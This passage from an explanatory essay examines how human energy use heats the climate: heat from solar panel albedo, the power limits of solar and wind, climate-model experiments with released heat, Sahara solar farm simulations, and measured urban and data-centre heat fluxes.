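Panel efficiency matters as well. The "power collected" in the formula is all the sunlight that the panel absorbs, and a panel of 20% efficiency turns only a fifth of the light falling on it into electricity. Balbi and Lingam leave this out and accordingly describe their result as a lower bound on the heating. If η is the efficiency, the heat added for each joule of electricity is

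(A − Aₚ)/η

More efficient panels produce more electricity from a given area, so people need to cover less ground, but the heat from that area stays the same. With a panel albedo of 0.1, the formula gives these values.

| Surface | Albedo | Heat per joule of electricity, 20% efficiency | Heat per joule of electricity, 40% efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ocean | 0.06 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Forest | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
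| Cropland | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Darker desert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| Bright desert | 0.45 | 1.75 | 0.9 |

In a bright desert, today's panels add more heat than they deliver in electricity. A nuclear power station adds even more heat per joule of electricity, because it converts only about a third of its heat and so releases about 3 joules for each joule it delivers. Burning fuel for warmth releases one joule for each joule of heat supplied, and whether solar power has an advantage over it depends on the site.

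Satellite measurements suggest that most existing solar farms are at the mild end of this range. *A global assessment of the effects of solar farms* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the ground at 116 large solar farms with the land around them, before and after construction. The farms had lowered the albedo by only 0.016 on average, partly because bare or planted ground remains between the rows of panels. The average drop was 0.010 on cropland and 0.025 on barren land. The largest drop was 0.088, at a site in the Arabian desert.

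If a typical site receives 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night, an albedo change of 0.016 adds 3.2 watts of heat per square metre. The usual estimate of a solar farm's output is 5.4 watts of electricity per square metre of land. That makes about 0.6 joules of added heat per joule of electricity, a fifth of what a nuclear station releases and a gain of a little over two doublings. This crude estimate suggests that the simple formula's answer of about two doublings holds for real panels, at least when the comparison is with electricity from a heat engine.

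Some studies report that solar farms cool their surroundings, but this does not mean that they cool the planet. Xu and colleagues found that the land surface at their sites was 0.49 K cooler by day. Yuan and colleagues explain part of the effect with an "effective albedo", which treats electricity as if it were reflected light. A panel that reflects 10% of sunlight and converts 20% to electricity then counts as reflecting 30%. This makes sense for the local surface, because the electricity leaves the site. But Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that reflected light adds to the energy leaving the top of the atmosphere, while electricity does not. Only the actual albedo counts for the planet's energy balance.

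The heat that solar panels add is no reason to hesitate about solar power today. Cowern and Ahn consider a worldwide programme that would cover 1.8 million square kilometres with panels by 2100, about 0.3% of the Earth's surface. Even if the panels were black and stood on desert with an albedo of 0.3 and 250 watts of sunlight per square metre, they would add only about 0.26 watts per square metre averaged over the planet, a tenth of the present forcing from greenhouse gases. *Net radiative forcing from widespread deployment of photovoltaics* (2009) finds that the greenhouse forcing panels avoid by replacing fossil fuels outweighs the forcing they add by darkening the surface.

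### How much power sunlight can supply

Land area also limits solar power. *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (Kopparapu, Kofman and colleagues, 2024) uses an output of 5.4 watts per square metre of land. At that output, solar farms on 2.4% of the world's land would match the energy people used in 2022. Farms on 23% of the land, an area the paper compares to Africa, would produce 185 terawatts, which is 3.2 doublings above today's use. Covering all land, including Antarctica, would produce 804 terawatts, or 5.3 doublings. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would pass that figure in about 185 years.

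Murphy's 2011 post on Do the Math arrives at about 7,000 terawatts from the same land. The post assumes 20% efficient panels with no gaps between them, and counts all the sunlight that the Earth does not reflect, including the part that the air absorbs before it reaches the ground. Real farms need space between the rows so that the panels don't shade each other. Better panels and denser rows will raise the output above 5.4 watts, and electricity does more useful work than the same amount of energy from the fuel it replaces. Together these might allow energy use to double two or three more times. However, climate models suggest that solar farms on anything like this scale would alter winds and rainfall well beyond their edges.

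Kopparapu and colleagues doubt that anyone will need so much energy. They cite research in which human well-being levels off once energy use reaches about 75 gigajoules per person a year, close to today's world average. Solar farms covering 3% of the land could supply that much to ten billion people.

The absolute ceiling is every ray of sunlight that reaches the Earth, 1.73 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 13 doublings. Collecting it all would require perfectly black collectors over the whole planet, above the clouds. The Earth would then absorb 340 watts per square metre instead of 238, and the energy-balance equation puts the surface 27 K higher:

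288 × (1/0.7)^(1/4) = 315 kelvins

In climate models, a runaway greenhouse starts when absorbed heat rises by between 10 and 30%, well before the 43% increase that would come from covering the whole planet with black collectors. The collectors would cause a 10% increase when they covered a little under a quarter of the planet and took in 40,000 terawatts, after energy use had doubled 10.9 times.

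Mullan and Haqq-Misra describe solar collectors that would reflect as much sunlight as the Earth does now. These could cover the whole planet without warming it and would gather 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would reach that limit in about 440 years.

### The limit on wind power

Wind power adds almost no heat, so energy use could grow past the heat limit if the supply of wind were large enough. The supply is small because only a little of the heat that air carries from the tropics towards the poles becomes motion. A stronger flow would even out the temperature difference that drives it, so the rate at which heat becomes motion has a maximum. *Physical limits of wind energy within the atmosphere* (Kleidon, 2020) calculates this maximum as about 1.7 watts per square metre, and observations give 2.1 to 2.5. By either figure, about 1% or less of the sunlight that the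 Earth absorbs becomes wind.

Turbines can capture only part of this, because each one slows the air and leaves less energy for the others. In Kleidon's model, the most productive fleet absorbs two thirds of the momentum that descends from the faster air above, and the wind near the ground slows by 42%. The turbines then remove 38% of the energy that friction at the surface would otherwise consume. They lose a third of it to turbulence in their wakes, which leaves 26% as electricity. Kleidon applies this share to the 2 watts per square metre that the atmosphere generates, which gives about 0.5 watts per square metre, or 250 terawatts over the Earth's entire surface, including the oceans.

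Jacobson and Lozej Archer (2012), in *Saturation wind power potential and its implications for wind energy*, also find a limit of more than 250 terawatts for turbines 100 metres tall, including about 80 terawatts over land and coastal waters. *Estimating maximum global land surface wind power extractability and associated climatic consequences* gives a range of 18 to 68 terawatts for land alone, using three methods.

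*Geophysical limits to global wind power* is an outlier, putting the limit at 400 terawatts or more near the surface and above 1,800 with turbines at high altitude. The larger number is hard to accept because it comes to 3.5 watts per square metre, more than the atmosphere is known to generate. Kleidon points out that the study's simulated atmosphere produced wind energy about 50% faster than the real one, and that in other simulations turbines in the jet streams yielded less than 0.1 watts per square metre.

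Existing wind farms already produce less power per square metre as they get larger. Nøst (2025), in *Power production and area usage of offshore wind*, analysed 31 farms in the North Sea. Farms smaller than 10 square kilometres can produce more than 6 watts per square metre, because fresh wind blows in from the sides. At 1,000 square kilometres, the output is about 1 watt per square metre, and the fitted curve levels off at 0.78 ± 0.58. *Geophysical potential for wind energy over the open oceans* finds that parts of the North Atlantic might sustain 6 watts per square metre over large areas. But a region like that draws energy from a wide stretch of atmosphere, so it can't raise the global total by much.

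Wind power on this scale would also disturb the climate, even though it would add no heat. In simulations of the maximum extraction over land, some effects were about as large as those of doubling carbon dioxide.

| Supply | Power (TW) | Doublings from 20.8 TW |
|---|---|---|
| Wind over land | 18 to 68 | up to 1.7 |
| Solar farms on 23% of land | 185 | 3.2 |
| Wind over the whole Earth | about 250 | 3.6 |
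| Solar farms on all land, at present output | 804 | 5.3 |
| Gapless panels on all land, 20% efficiency | 7,000 | 8.4 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 173,000 | 13.0 |

Wind would therefore fall short of demand before energy use had doubled five times, when released heat starts to cause about 1 K of warming. Biomass would also fall short, since Kleidon estimates that photovoltaic panels convert sunlight about a hundred times as efficiently as wind or plants do. So would the tides, which dissipate less than 4 terawatts in total. Of the renewable sources, only sunlight could supply enough energy to reach the heat limit.

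### Sunlight collected in space

Far more sunlight is available in space than reaches the Earth, and engineers have long proposed collecting it in orbit and beaming it down as microwaves. Unlike sunlight collected on the ground, this light would have missed the Earth, so every joule that arrives adds heat to the planet, just like energy from a reactor. Balbi and Lingam treat it as energy fed in from outside.

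A solar power satellite sheds its own waste heat into space, however, so only the beam it sends down heats the Earth. If the receiver on the ground turns 85% of the beam into electricity, each joule of electricity brings about 1.2 joules of heat, against 3 for a nuclear station. This allows 1.3 more doublings of energy use before reaching the same heat limit. Per joule of electricity, the satellite still adds about twice as much heat as an average solar farm on the ground, by the estimate above.

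Orbiting mirrors that direct extra sunlight onto solar farms would be the worst choice. The panels would absorb 90% of the extra light and convert 20% to electricity, producing 4.5 joules of heat for each joule of electricity. Only a collector between the Earth and the Sun would have a net cooling effect, because it would also block light that the Earth would otherwise have absorbed.

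## Climate-model experiments with released heat and solar farms

The warming formula treats the planet as a single point, so it can't show where the heat goes. A general circulation model can, because it divides the atmosphere into boxes, typically one to a few hundred kilometres across, and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them over short time steps. It also includes continents, mountains, seasons and clouds. In the model, researchers can release heat over eastern China, follow it downwind, and see whether it moves a storm track or thins the clouds over another continent.

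These models also produce weather, which hides small effects. Two runs that start from almost identical conditions drift apart within weeks, so a heated run will differ from an unheated one even if the heat does nothing. Researchers therefore make several control runs without the heat and compare the change with the spread among them:

r = |Δ|/σ

Δ is the difference between the heated run and the average control, and σ is the standard deviation of the controls. Llewellyn and Washington (1977), in *Regional and Global Aspects*, a chapter of a US National Research Council assessment of energy and climate, calculate how to interpret r when there are only five controls. A difference of 2σ has a 23% chance of being random, and one of 4σ still has a 5% chance. In their model, the average January temperature 1.5 kilometres up varied by 1 to 3 °C between runs at middle latitudes. Averaging over more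 Januaries reduces the random error only in inverse proportion to the square root of their number, so reducing an error of 2 °C to 0.1 °C takes 400 Januaries.

### Heat over whole continents

The first estimates of where waste heat would warm the planet most came from simpler models. As Llewellyn and Washington recount, in 1969 the American climatologist William Sellers divided the Earth into 10° latitude bands and added 20 watts of heat per square metre, about the level of a Type I civilisation. In his model, the tropics warmed by about 11 °C and the region near the North Pole by about 20 °C, enough to remove the permanent ice. The simple formula gives 6 °C of warming for the same heat, or about 15 °C if feedbacks multiply the warming by 2.6. But Sellers's model did not calculate air movement and handled clouds crudely.

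In 1971, Warren Washington of the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado simulated the effect of released heat in a general circulation model. He added 24 watts per square metre to all land and ice under January conditions. Within 15 days the surface had warmed by 1 to 2 °C in the tropics and by 8 °C over Siberia and northern Canada, after which temperatures levelled off. The far north warmed most because it gets little or no sunlight in January, so the added heat was large compared with the natural supply.

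Estimates of the total heat released in this run differ. The land alone covers 149 million square kilometres, which at 24 watts per square metre gives 3,600 terawatts. Kroemer, Williams and Gilchrist (1979), in *Impact of Waste Heat on Simulated Climate*, estimated the total at about ten times the 300 terawatts in their own largest runs. Llewellyn and Washington's comparison with a later experiment implies only 1,800 terawatts. All these figures exceed 1,000 terawatts, and the largest is 7.4 doublings above today's energy use, close to the level at which the simple formula gives 3 K of warming.

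The run can't test that figure, though, because Washington held the sea surface temperature fixed. Warm air from the land blew over the ocean and lost heat to water that never got warmer, so the heat left the model without radiating to space. This is probably why the temperature settled in two weeks, whereas a real ocean would keep warming for decades and cool the air less and less. Llewellyn and Washington warn against treating these runs as true climate-change experiments.

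Washington's 1972 experiment used a more plausible amount of heat. He assumed 20 billion people using 15 kilowatts each, or 300 terawatts, and distributed the heat according to the population density of the time. The most crowded areas received about 37 watts per square metre. Washington made four runs: a control, one with the heat added, one with the same amount removed, and one with only a small random error in the starting conditions.

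All three runs differed from the control by up to 10 °C in the same parts of the northern hemisphere. Removing heat had apparently warmed the same regions as adding it, probably because Washington compared all three runs with a single control. If that control had a cold January over Siberia, every other run would look warm there.

Washington concluded that he couldn't separate the effect of the heat from the model's natural fluctuations. This does not show that 300 terawatts would be harmless, because an average over 29 simulated days couldn't have detected the expected warming. Spread over the whole planet, that much heat is 0.6 watts per square metre. The formula gives less than 0.5 K of warming for this, even with feedbacks, and only after the ocean has had time to respond.

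The effect of concentrated heat is easier to detect. For the 1977 assessment, Llewellyn and Washington modelled a city stretching from the Atlantic seaboard to the Great Lakes and Florida, with Manhattan's energy use of 90 watts per square metre throughout. The air near the ground warmed by up to 12 °C, but 1.5 kilometres up the change was no more than one or two times the spread among the control runs. The run simulated January, when cold air near the ground mixes little with the air above and so traps the heat. Williams, Kromer and Gilchrist (1979), in *The Impact of Waste Heat Release on Climate*, report that Washington and a colleague later repeated the run for July with an improved model and found a maximum warming of only 3 °C. Neither run showed a clear effect downwind over the Atlantic or Europe.

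Llewellyn and Washington concluded that waste heat could have sizable effects at levels far above those of the 1970s, but that nobody could yet say whether it would seriously affect the climate. They cited an estimate by the British meteorologist John Sawyer that heat release over western Europe and the eastern United States would have to rise fiftyfold before it affected natural fluctuations there. They expected to need models that joined the atmosphere to the ocean, snow and ice.

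The problem seemed more urgent then because people expected energy use to grow faster than it has. In one projection in the chapter, the world would use 70 terawatts by 2000 and 200 by 2050. In 2025, it used less than a third of the amount projected for 2000.

### Energy parks and megalopolises

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, was then studying a future in which a few enormous "energy parks" at sea would supply the world. Its researchers wanted to know how releasing all the waste heat at one or two points would affect the climate. With the UK Meteorological Office, they ran a model of the northern hemisphere with five layers of air and a grid of about 3°. Each run simulated 80 days of January weather. The researchers averaged the last 40 days and compared the results with three control runs.

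Williams and colleagues describe five runs. Each park covered four grid boxes, an area about the size of Sweden. In the largest runs, each park released 150 terawatts, or 375 watts per square metre, which is more than the Earth absorbs from the Sun on average.

| Parks | Heat released | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest of England and east of Japan | 150 TW each | Large changes in pressure across the hemisphere |
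| West of Africa and east of Japan | 150 TW each | Much heavier rain at the African park, weaker effects elsewhere |
| Southwest of England only | 150 TW | Same pattern around the Atlantic park as in the first run |
| Southwest of England and east of Japan | 75 TW each | Weaker Atlantic pattern, little change over the Pacific |
| Southwest of England and east of Japan, heat put into the sea | 150 TW each | Sea surface 4 K warmer at the parks, strong Atlantic pattern |

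In the last run, the heat first entered a layer of seawater 10 metres deep. If the water had kept all the heat, it would have warmed by nearly 0.8 K a day. Instead, its temperature settled about 4 K above normal because evaporation carried away much of the heat, and part of the vapour fell again as rain over the parks. The local warming was about 0.01 K for each watt per square metre, compared with 0.3 K in the global formula without feedbacks. Heat can spread sideways out of a small region, so local results greatly understate how much the same flux would warm the whole planet.

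All four runs with the park off England produced a similar pattern, with higher pressure over and to the west of the park and lower pressure to the east. Williams and colleagues relied on this repetition more than on formal statistics because they had only three controls and one run for each arrangement. The runs with the park off Japan did not show a consistent pattern. Murphy, Gilchrist and colleagues (1976), in *The Impact of Waste Heat Release on Simulated Global Climate*, had already found in the first two runs that the response depended on the parks' location. They urged great care in interpreting the results because the models of the day did not simulate climate realistically.

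In the next set of runs, Kroemer and colleagues moved the heat to land, releasing 300, 50 and then 30 terawatts over six regions where they expected dense population or heavy energy use, including areas in North America, Europe, India, China and Japan. With 300 terawatts, the heated areas warmed by about 8 °C in China, 5 °C in North America and 4 °C in Europe, while parts of Canada and Siberia cooled by 10 °C. The response was only slightly smaller with 50 terawatts, but with 30 it was generally indistinguishable from noise.

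Kroemer and colleagues took this as evidence of strongly nonlinear behaviour, but chance is at least as good an explanation for much of the pattern. The response hardly shrank when the released heat was cut sixfold, as would be expected if the differences were random. All these runs were also compared with the same three controls, so any peculiarity of the controls affected every comparison. Such runs agreed poorly with one another. Greenland, for example, warmed by 6 °C in the 300-terawatt run but cooled by 6 °C in NCAR's experiment with the eastern United States. The warming over the heated areas is more believable, because it has an obvious physical cause and also appeared over almost all of them at 50 terawatts.

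### Heat from actual energy use

Three decades later, faster computers allowed much longer runs, and researchers turned from imaginary parks to actual energy use. Flanner's *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* used national statistics on fossil and nuclear energy. Flanner distributed each country's total by population density, added rough daily and seasonal cycles, and released the heat into the lowest layer of the model's atmosphere. The heat averaged 0.028 watts per square metre globally for 2005, 0.06 for a projected 2040 and 0.19 for one projection of 2100. The 2100 figure equals about 97 terawatts, the result of 2% annual growth from 2005. Heat from fossil and nuclear energy was about 0.034 watts per square metre in 2025, slightly below this path.

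Flanner let the simulated climate settle at each level of heat. *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* reports statistically significant warming over whole continents only for the 2100 projection, where it was 0.4 to 0.9 °C. The energy-balance formula with feedbacks gives a global average of 0.15 °C for that much heat. The warming on those continents was about three to six times larger because people release the heat where they live.

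Neither the 2005 nor the 2040 heat had a significant effect on that scale, but individual grid boxes were already significantly warmer wherever the present-day flux exceeded 3 watts per square metre, as it does in the Netherlands. In those boxes, the turbulent layer of air near the ground also grew deeper, and soot and other particles stayed in the atmosphere slightly longer. NCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux* notes that released heat over the United States and western Europe is up to 40% of the local forcing from carbon dioxide.

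Zhang, Cai and Hu (2013), in *Energy consumption and the unexplained winter warming*, added heat to an NCAR model at the 86 grid points where energy use exceeded 0.4 watts per square metre. The added heat totalled 6.67 terawatts, 42% of world energy use in 2006. Their five 100-year runs gave 475 usable years. The global average temperature rose by less than 0.01 K, but winters warmed by up to 1 K in northern Asia and up to 0.8 K on the Canadian prairies, far from most of the added heat. Parts of western Europe cooled. The heat had shifted the winds, which brought mild air to some regions and Arctic air to others.

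The pattern resembled observed warming in northern Asia and North America, where winters warmed more between the middle and the end of the 20th century than models with greenhouse gases could explain. Zhang and colleagues proposed waste heat as the missing cause. Mark McCarthy of the UK Met Office called the size of the effect "quite surprising" in the Science News article *Human-made waste heat warms climate*.

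The simulated warming correlated moderately with the unexplained warming in winter (0.52) and autumn (0.60), but only weakly in spring (0.11) and summer (0.22). A correlation of 0.52 accounts for about a quarter of the variation from place to place. The heated runs were long, but the control that Zhang and colleagues subtracted from all of them contained only 95 usable years. If winters in a region differ by 2 K from year to year, the 95-year average has an error of about 0.2 K, which extra heated runs can't reduce. That error is too small to hide changes of 1 K, but it might hide the fainter parts of the pattern.

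There is also some doubt about how much heat the model received. Zhang and colleagues give a global average of 0.05 watts per square metre, but 6.67 terawatts spread over the Earth comes to only 0.013. An average of 0.05 would take about 26 terawatts, more than the world uses.

Simulations with a later version of the NCAR model provide a partial check. In *Seasonal Climatic Effects and Feedbacks of Anthropogenic Heat Release*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) used satellite images of lights at night to map the released heat, then simulated the years 1992 to 2013 five times with it and five times without. The heat warmed northern Eurasia by 0.83 K in winter, which agrees well with the earlier result. But it cooled central and northern North America in winter, where Zhang and colleagues had found much of their warming. In summer, it warmed central and western Europe by 0.46 K.

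Chen and colleagues trace much of the effect to clouds. Warmer air near the ground made the lower atmosphere less stable, which reduced low cloud over Europe in summer and let more sunlight through. The extra sunlight over Europe and north-eastern Eurasia was 3 to 10 watts per square metre, far more than the waste heat itself. A one-line energy balance cannot include this mechanism. Clouds are also among the least certain parts of any climate model, and Chen and colleagues say that attributing cloud changes to the heat is very hard.

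*Anthropogenic heat due to energy consumption contributes to cooler and wetter summers* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) also uses an NCAR model. It examines Southwest China, where the average heat release rose from 0.06 watts per square metre in 1992 to a peak of 0.37 in 2019. In its simulations, the heat makes summers there cooler, a result that would seem odd from the energy balance alone.

The results also depend on how modellers add the heat. Zhang, Cai and Hu warmed the lowest 130 metres of air directly. Chen and colleagues did much the same, but in earlier work they had added the heat as infrared radiation and found 1 to 2 K of warming in high latitudes. Llewellyn and Washington expected the height of release to matter little over large regions, since rising air usually mixes the heat upwards. But Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026) report in their review, *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban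 Climate Systems*, that the place where a model releases heat in cities can change its thermal effect by as much as tenfold.

The heat people release today has a tiny global effect in all these models, as the formula predicts. The regional effects could be real, but the results match only in northern Eurasia, and only between two models from the same family. In both, the added heat could not change the sea-surface temperature.

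### Solar farms in the Sahara

Solar farms also add heat, because they darken the ground. The best-known simulations put them in the Sahara. In *Impacts of large-scale Sahara solar farms on global climate* (2022), Lu and colleagues used EC-Earth, a European model that simulates the ocean, sea ice and vegetation as well as the atmosphere. They simulated panels over 20% and then 50% of the desert by changing the albedo of the ground.

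| | 20% of the Sahara | 50% of the Sahara |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 91 TW | 218 TW |
| Local warming | 1.5 °C | 2.5 °C |
| Extra local rain | 0.1 mm a day | 0.4 mm a day |
| Global warming | 0.16 °C | 0.39 °C |
| Loss of Arctic sea ice | 0.7% | 5.3% |

The dark panels heat the desert, and the hot air rises and draws in moister air. This brings rain, which allows plants to grow. The plants are darker than sand, so they strengthen the warming. Stuff (2024) compares the result to the green Sahara of about 5,000 years ago. In the larger case, rainfall increases by nearly 150 millimetres a year, which is a lot for a desert. If the plants shaded the panels as much as possible, output would fall from 218 to 189 terawatts.

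In the simulations, rain increases in the Sahara but decreases in some other regions. The tropical rain belt moves towards the pole, and the Amazon suffers drought and loses forest. Tropical cyclones become more active near coasts, while the swings of El Niño weaken. *Impacts of Large-Scale Sahara Solar Farms on Global Climate and Vegetation Cover* attributes the strong Arctic warming to a greater flow of heat towards the poles, and argues that these distant effects could offset the benefits to the region. In further work, Lu found more cloud, and therefore less solar power, in southern Europe, India, Southeast Asia, eastern Australia and the western United States.

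The global warming in these runs provides a rough check on the previous section's estimate of the heat that panels add. At 0.8 K per watt per square metre, warming of 0.16 and 0.39 °C requires about 100 and 250 terawatts of added heat. In both cases, that is about 1.1 joules of heat for each joule of electricity, which falls between the values calculated above for 20%-efficient panels on darker desert (0.75) and bright desert (1.75). The agreement is limited evidence, because the simulated warming includes changes in plants and clouds, and EC-Earth may be more or less sensitive than the average model. But it supports the claim that desert panels heat the planet much less than nuclear stations supplying the same electricity, though much more than having no panels.

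The output figures assume panels packed edge to edge. The Sahara covers about 9 million square kilometres, so 91 terawatts from a fifth of it is 50 watts per square metre, about nine times the usual estimate for solar farms. At the usual 5.4 watts per square metre, the same area would supply about 10 terawatts, half of present world energy use. Spaced panels would also darken the ground less, as Xu and colleagues' satellite data show, so a real farm of that size would probably change the climate less than the one Lu modelled.

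This difference of scale may also explain why satellite measurements show cooler ground at most existing farms, while the model predicts a hotter desert. The air over a farm a few kilometres wide comes from elsewhere, but a farm covering a fifth of the Sahara would change the weather around it. Lu warns that the simulations leave out desert dust, which carries nutrients to the Amazon and affects how much sunlight the region reflects. Including dust might amplify the effects.

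Solar farms would not bring rain to every desert. According to pv magazine's *Large-scale PV could intensify water stress in China's Tarim Basin* (2026), a regional simulation found that high-efficiency panels across the Taklamakan Desert could worsen water shortages, particularly in the populated areas around its edges. Samanta and Rehfeld propose testing such simulations against observations of existing farms in *Simulating Climate Responses to Large-Scale Photovoltaic Deployment with PlaSim* (2026). NAISS, Sweden's national supercomputing organisation, has granted computing time until June 2027 for further simulations with massive solar farms across the globe.

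### Runs above 1,000 terawatts

Most of these experiments used far less heat than the levels at which the formula predicts dangerous warming. The next table lists the main ones in order of heat released.

| Experiment | Heat (TW) | Doublings from 20.8 TW | Length | Could the added heat warm the sea? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington (1971) | 1,800 to 3,600 | 6.4 to 7.4 | weeks | no |
| Washington (1972) | 300 | 3.8 | weeks | no |
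| IIASA energy parks | 150 and 300 | 2.8 and 3.8 | 80 days | in one run, only at the parks |
| IIASA megalopolises | 30, 50 and 300 | 0.5, 1.3 and 3.8 | 80 days | no |
| Flanner, projection for 2100 | 97 | 2.2 | until the climate settled | not compared here |
| Chen and colleagues | about 15 | below today's level | five runs of 22 years | no |
| Zhang, Cai and Hu | 6.67 | below today's level | five runs of 100 years | no |

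Washington's 1971 run is still the only one with more than 1,000 terawatts of released heat. Nobody appears to have published a simulation in which that much heat warms a full ocean as well as the air. The estimates of 3 K or 12 K of warming therefore come from energy-balance calculations and from climate models run with more sunlight or more carbon dioxide. They assume that a watt of released heat has the same effect as a watt from added sunlight or carbon dioxide.

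That assumption is reasonable for the global average, since the planet has to radiate the energy away whatever its source. It is less reliable for particular places and seasons. Sunlight is strongest in the tropics and in summer, but people release most of their heat on northern continents, including at night and in winter, when the air near the ground mixes least. Washington's 8 °C over Siberia and Flanner's continental warming both suggest that the inhabited north would pass any given limit before the planet as a whole. Clouds could also raise or lower the global figure if they react differently to heat at the ground than to sunlight.

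A modern test would need little computing by the standards of climate research. It would take a model with a full ocean, several runs with perhaps 10 watts per square metre of released heat, averaged over the planet but placed where people live, and a few centuries of simulated time. An effect of several kelvins would be much larger than the noise that obscured the results of the 1970s experiments.

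## Measurements of released heat

Some places already release as much heat per square metre as the whole planet would after eight or more doublings of energy use. They show how much heat people release and how the nearby air responds, but they can't replace the missing climate simulation, because they are small and the wind blows through them.

In 1833 Luke Howard, a chemist who studied London's weather, listed the city's fires, factories and inhabitants as sources of warmth. He was surprised that "the effect on the thermometer is not more considerable", as Li and colleagues recount in their review. In 1878 Eaton used coal consumption to estimate that London released about 12 watts per square metre over 306 square kilometres.

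Eaton also worked out how fast London would warm if none of this heat escaped. Warming a column of air 30 metres tall by 1 K takes about 36,000 joules per square metre of ground, and 12 watts supply 43,000 joules in an hour. The air would warm by 1.2 K an hour, or 1.4 K with body heat and other sources. After a day, London would be more than 30 K warmer than the countryside. Since it wasn't, nearly all the heat must have been leaving the city.

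In the table, the last column gives the number of doublings after which the planet's average flux would equal the local one.

| Place | Heat released (W/m²) | Doublings from today's global average |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Earth, 2025 | 0.041 | 0 |
| Continental United States, 2005 | 0.39 | 3.2 |
| Western Europe, 2005 | 0.68 | 4.1 |
| Upper Rhine region, about 1980 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Modern suburbs | a few | 6 to 7 |
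| London, 1878 | 12 | 8.2 |
| Sheffield, built-up area, 1952 | 19 | 8.9 |
| Central London, recent | 58 to 124 | 10.5 to 11.6 |
| Dense city cores | up to several hundred | about 13 |
| Shinjuku in Tokyo, winter peak | 1,590 | 15.2 |
| One data centre building in Phoenix | up to 6,000 | 17.2 |

The Upper Rhine figure is an average over 27,500 square kilometres of towns, farms and forest, but the urban and industrial parts released about 30 watts per square metre. If the whole planet released heat at the region's average rate, it would warm by about 0.5 K without feedbacks and 1.3 K with them.

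### How researchers estimate the flux

Most estimates start from fuel and electricity records. Researchers assume that all the energy becomes heat, then distribute a national or city total over a map using population, traffic, buildings or satellite images of lights at night. The total is fairly reliable, but the local values are much less so. The timing can also be wrong, because walls and floors store heat and release it hours later.

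A second method uses the energy balance of a block of city, including its buildings and the air around them:

Q* + Q_F = Q_H + Q_E + Q_S + δQ_A

Q* is the net radiation the block receives, and Q_F is the heat that people release. On the other side of the equation, Q_H is the heat that rising air carries away, Q_E the heat that leaves in water vapour, Q_S the heat that goes into storage, and δQ_A the heat that the wind removes sideways. Researchers measure or model the other terms and take Q_F as the remainder, so it contains all the errors in those terms. If net radiation is 500 watts per square metre on a sunny day, a 10% error in it is 50 watts per square metre, which is more than most cities release over the same area.

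Researchers can do the same calculation for every part of a city using satellite measurements of surface temperature and reflected light. But the measurements require clear skies, and each satellite pass captures only one moment.

Estimates for the same city can therefore differ widely. For London, local inventories give averages of 6 to 11 watts per square metre, and global datasets give 9 to 22. For central Singapore, two global datasets give 23 and 27, but three others give 125 to 210. Those three annual averages are higher than the 113 that a local survey found for a commercial district at its busiest hour.

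Estimates of released heat can also be checked against world energy use. One dataset in Li and colleagues' review gives an average of 0.19 watts of released heat per square metre of land for 2016. Over the world's 149 million square kilometres of land, that is 28 terawatts, well above world energy use even in 2025.

### How much cities warm

Suppose the air between a city's buildings loses λ watts per square metre for each degree it warms. Extra heat Q_F then raises its temperature by

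ΔT = Q_F/λ

Li and colleagues estimate λ from how quickly the air exchanges heat with the surfaces below and the atmosphere above. A typical value is 100, which gives 0.01 K of warming for each watt per square metre. The temperature settles in about 2 to 17 minutes.

They also collected 79 estimates from 42 modelling studies. The median is 0.017 K per watt per square metre, and the middle half of the studies lie between 0.008 and 0.029. At the median, the heat Eaton calculated would have warmed London by only 0.2 K, which explains why Howard saw so little effect.

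Field measurements are scarcer, because the effect of released heat is hard to separate from the effects of buildings and greenery, which also differ between busy and quiet districts. A study in Tokyo and Osaka addressed this problem by comparing weekdays with weekends. Heat release fell by about half at weekends in commercial districts but hardly changed in nearby residential districts. On calm, clear days, the temperature difference between the two kinds of district shrank in proportion to the drop in heat release, by about 0.01 K per watt per square metre in the afternoon.

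Much of the spread among the modelling studies has a physical cause. The median rises from 0.007 on summer days to 0.063 on winter nights, when the air mixes least. Differences in method add to the spread. Some researchers count the energy buildings use, while others count the heat that leaves them. One widely used model applies the heat figure only to paved and built-up ground but averages the temperature over parks and gardens as well, so the result depends on how much of the area is paved.

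### The air-conditioning loop

An air conditioner moves heat from a room to the street and adds heat from the electricity it uses. Most of the room's heat came from outdoors, so over a day or so most of the net heat added to the street comes from the electricity. The warmer street makes nearby air conditioners use more electricity. In earlier modelling reported by Gizmodo, home air conditioning warms Phoenix by about 1 °C at night.

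The strength of this loop depends on g, the extra heat that people release for each degree of warming divided by the extra heat that the city loses. The loop multiplies the final warming by 1/(1 − g), so it would run away only if g approached 1. In simulations of Osaka on summer days, each degree of warming increases the heat released in commercial areas by 4.9 watts per square metre and the heat lost by 50. In residential areas, the increases are 1.2 to 1.4 watts and 6 to 7 watts. The ratios are therefore about 0.1 and 0.2, and the loop increases the warming by about 11% in commercial areas and 25% in residential areas.

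In winter the loop works in reverse, because people heat their buildings less when the air is warmer. In global simulations that Li and colleagues cite, the annual reduction in heating is several times larger than the increase in cooling.

### Temperatures around data centres

Large data centres release a lot of heat from a small site. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes the first direct comparison of air temperatures upwind and downwind of data centres. Between June and October 2025, David Sailor and colleagues drove cars with fast temperature sensors around four sites near Phoenix, with capacities of 36 to 169 megawatts. The air downwind was 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer on average and up to 2.2 °C warmer at times. The team detected the effect up to about 500 metres away. Sailor expects to find larger effects in other weather.

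Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues (2026) claim a much larger effect in *The data heat island effect*. They used satellite measurements of ground temperature around several thousand data centres outside dense cities, and compared the months around each opening with the years before. The ground at the sites was warmer by an average of 2 °C and by as much as 9.1 °C, and some warming extended as far as 10 kilometres. They estimate that the warming could affect more than 340 million people.

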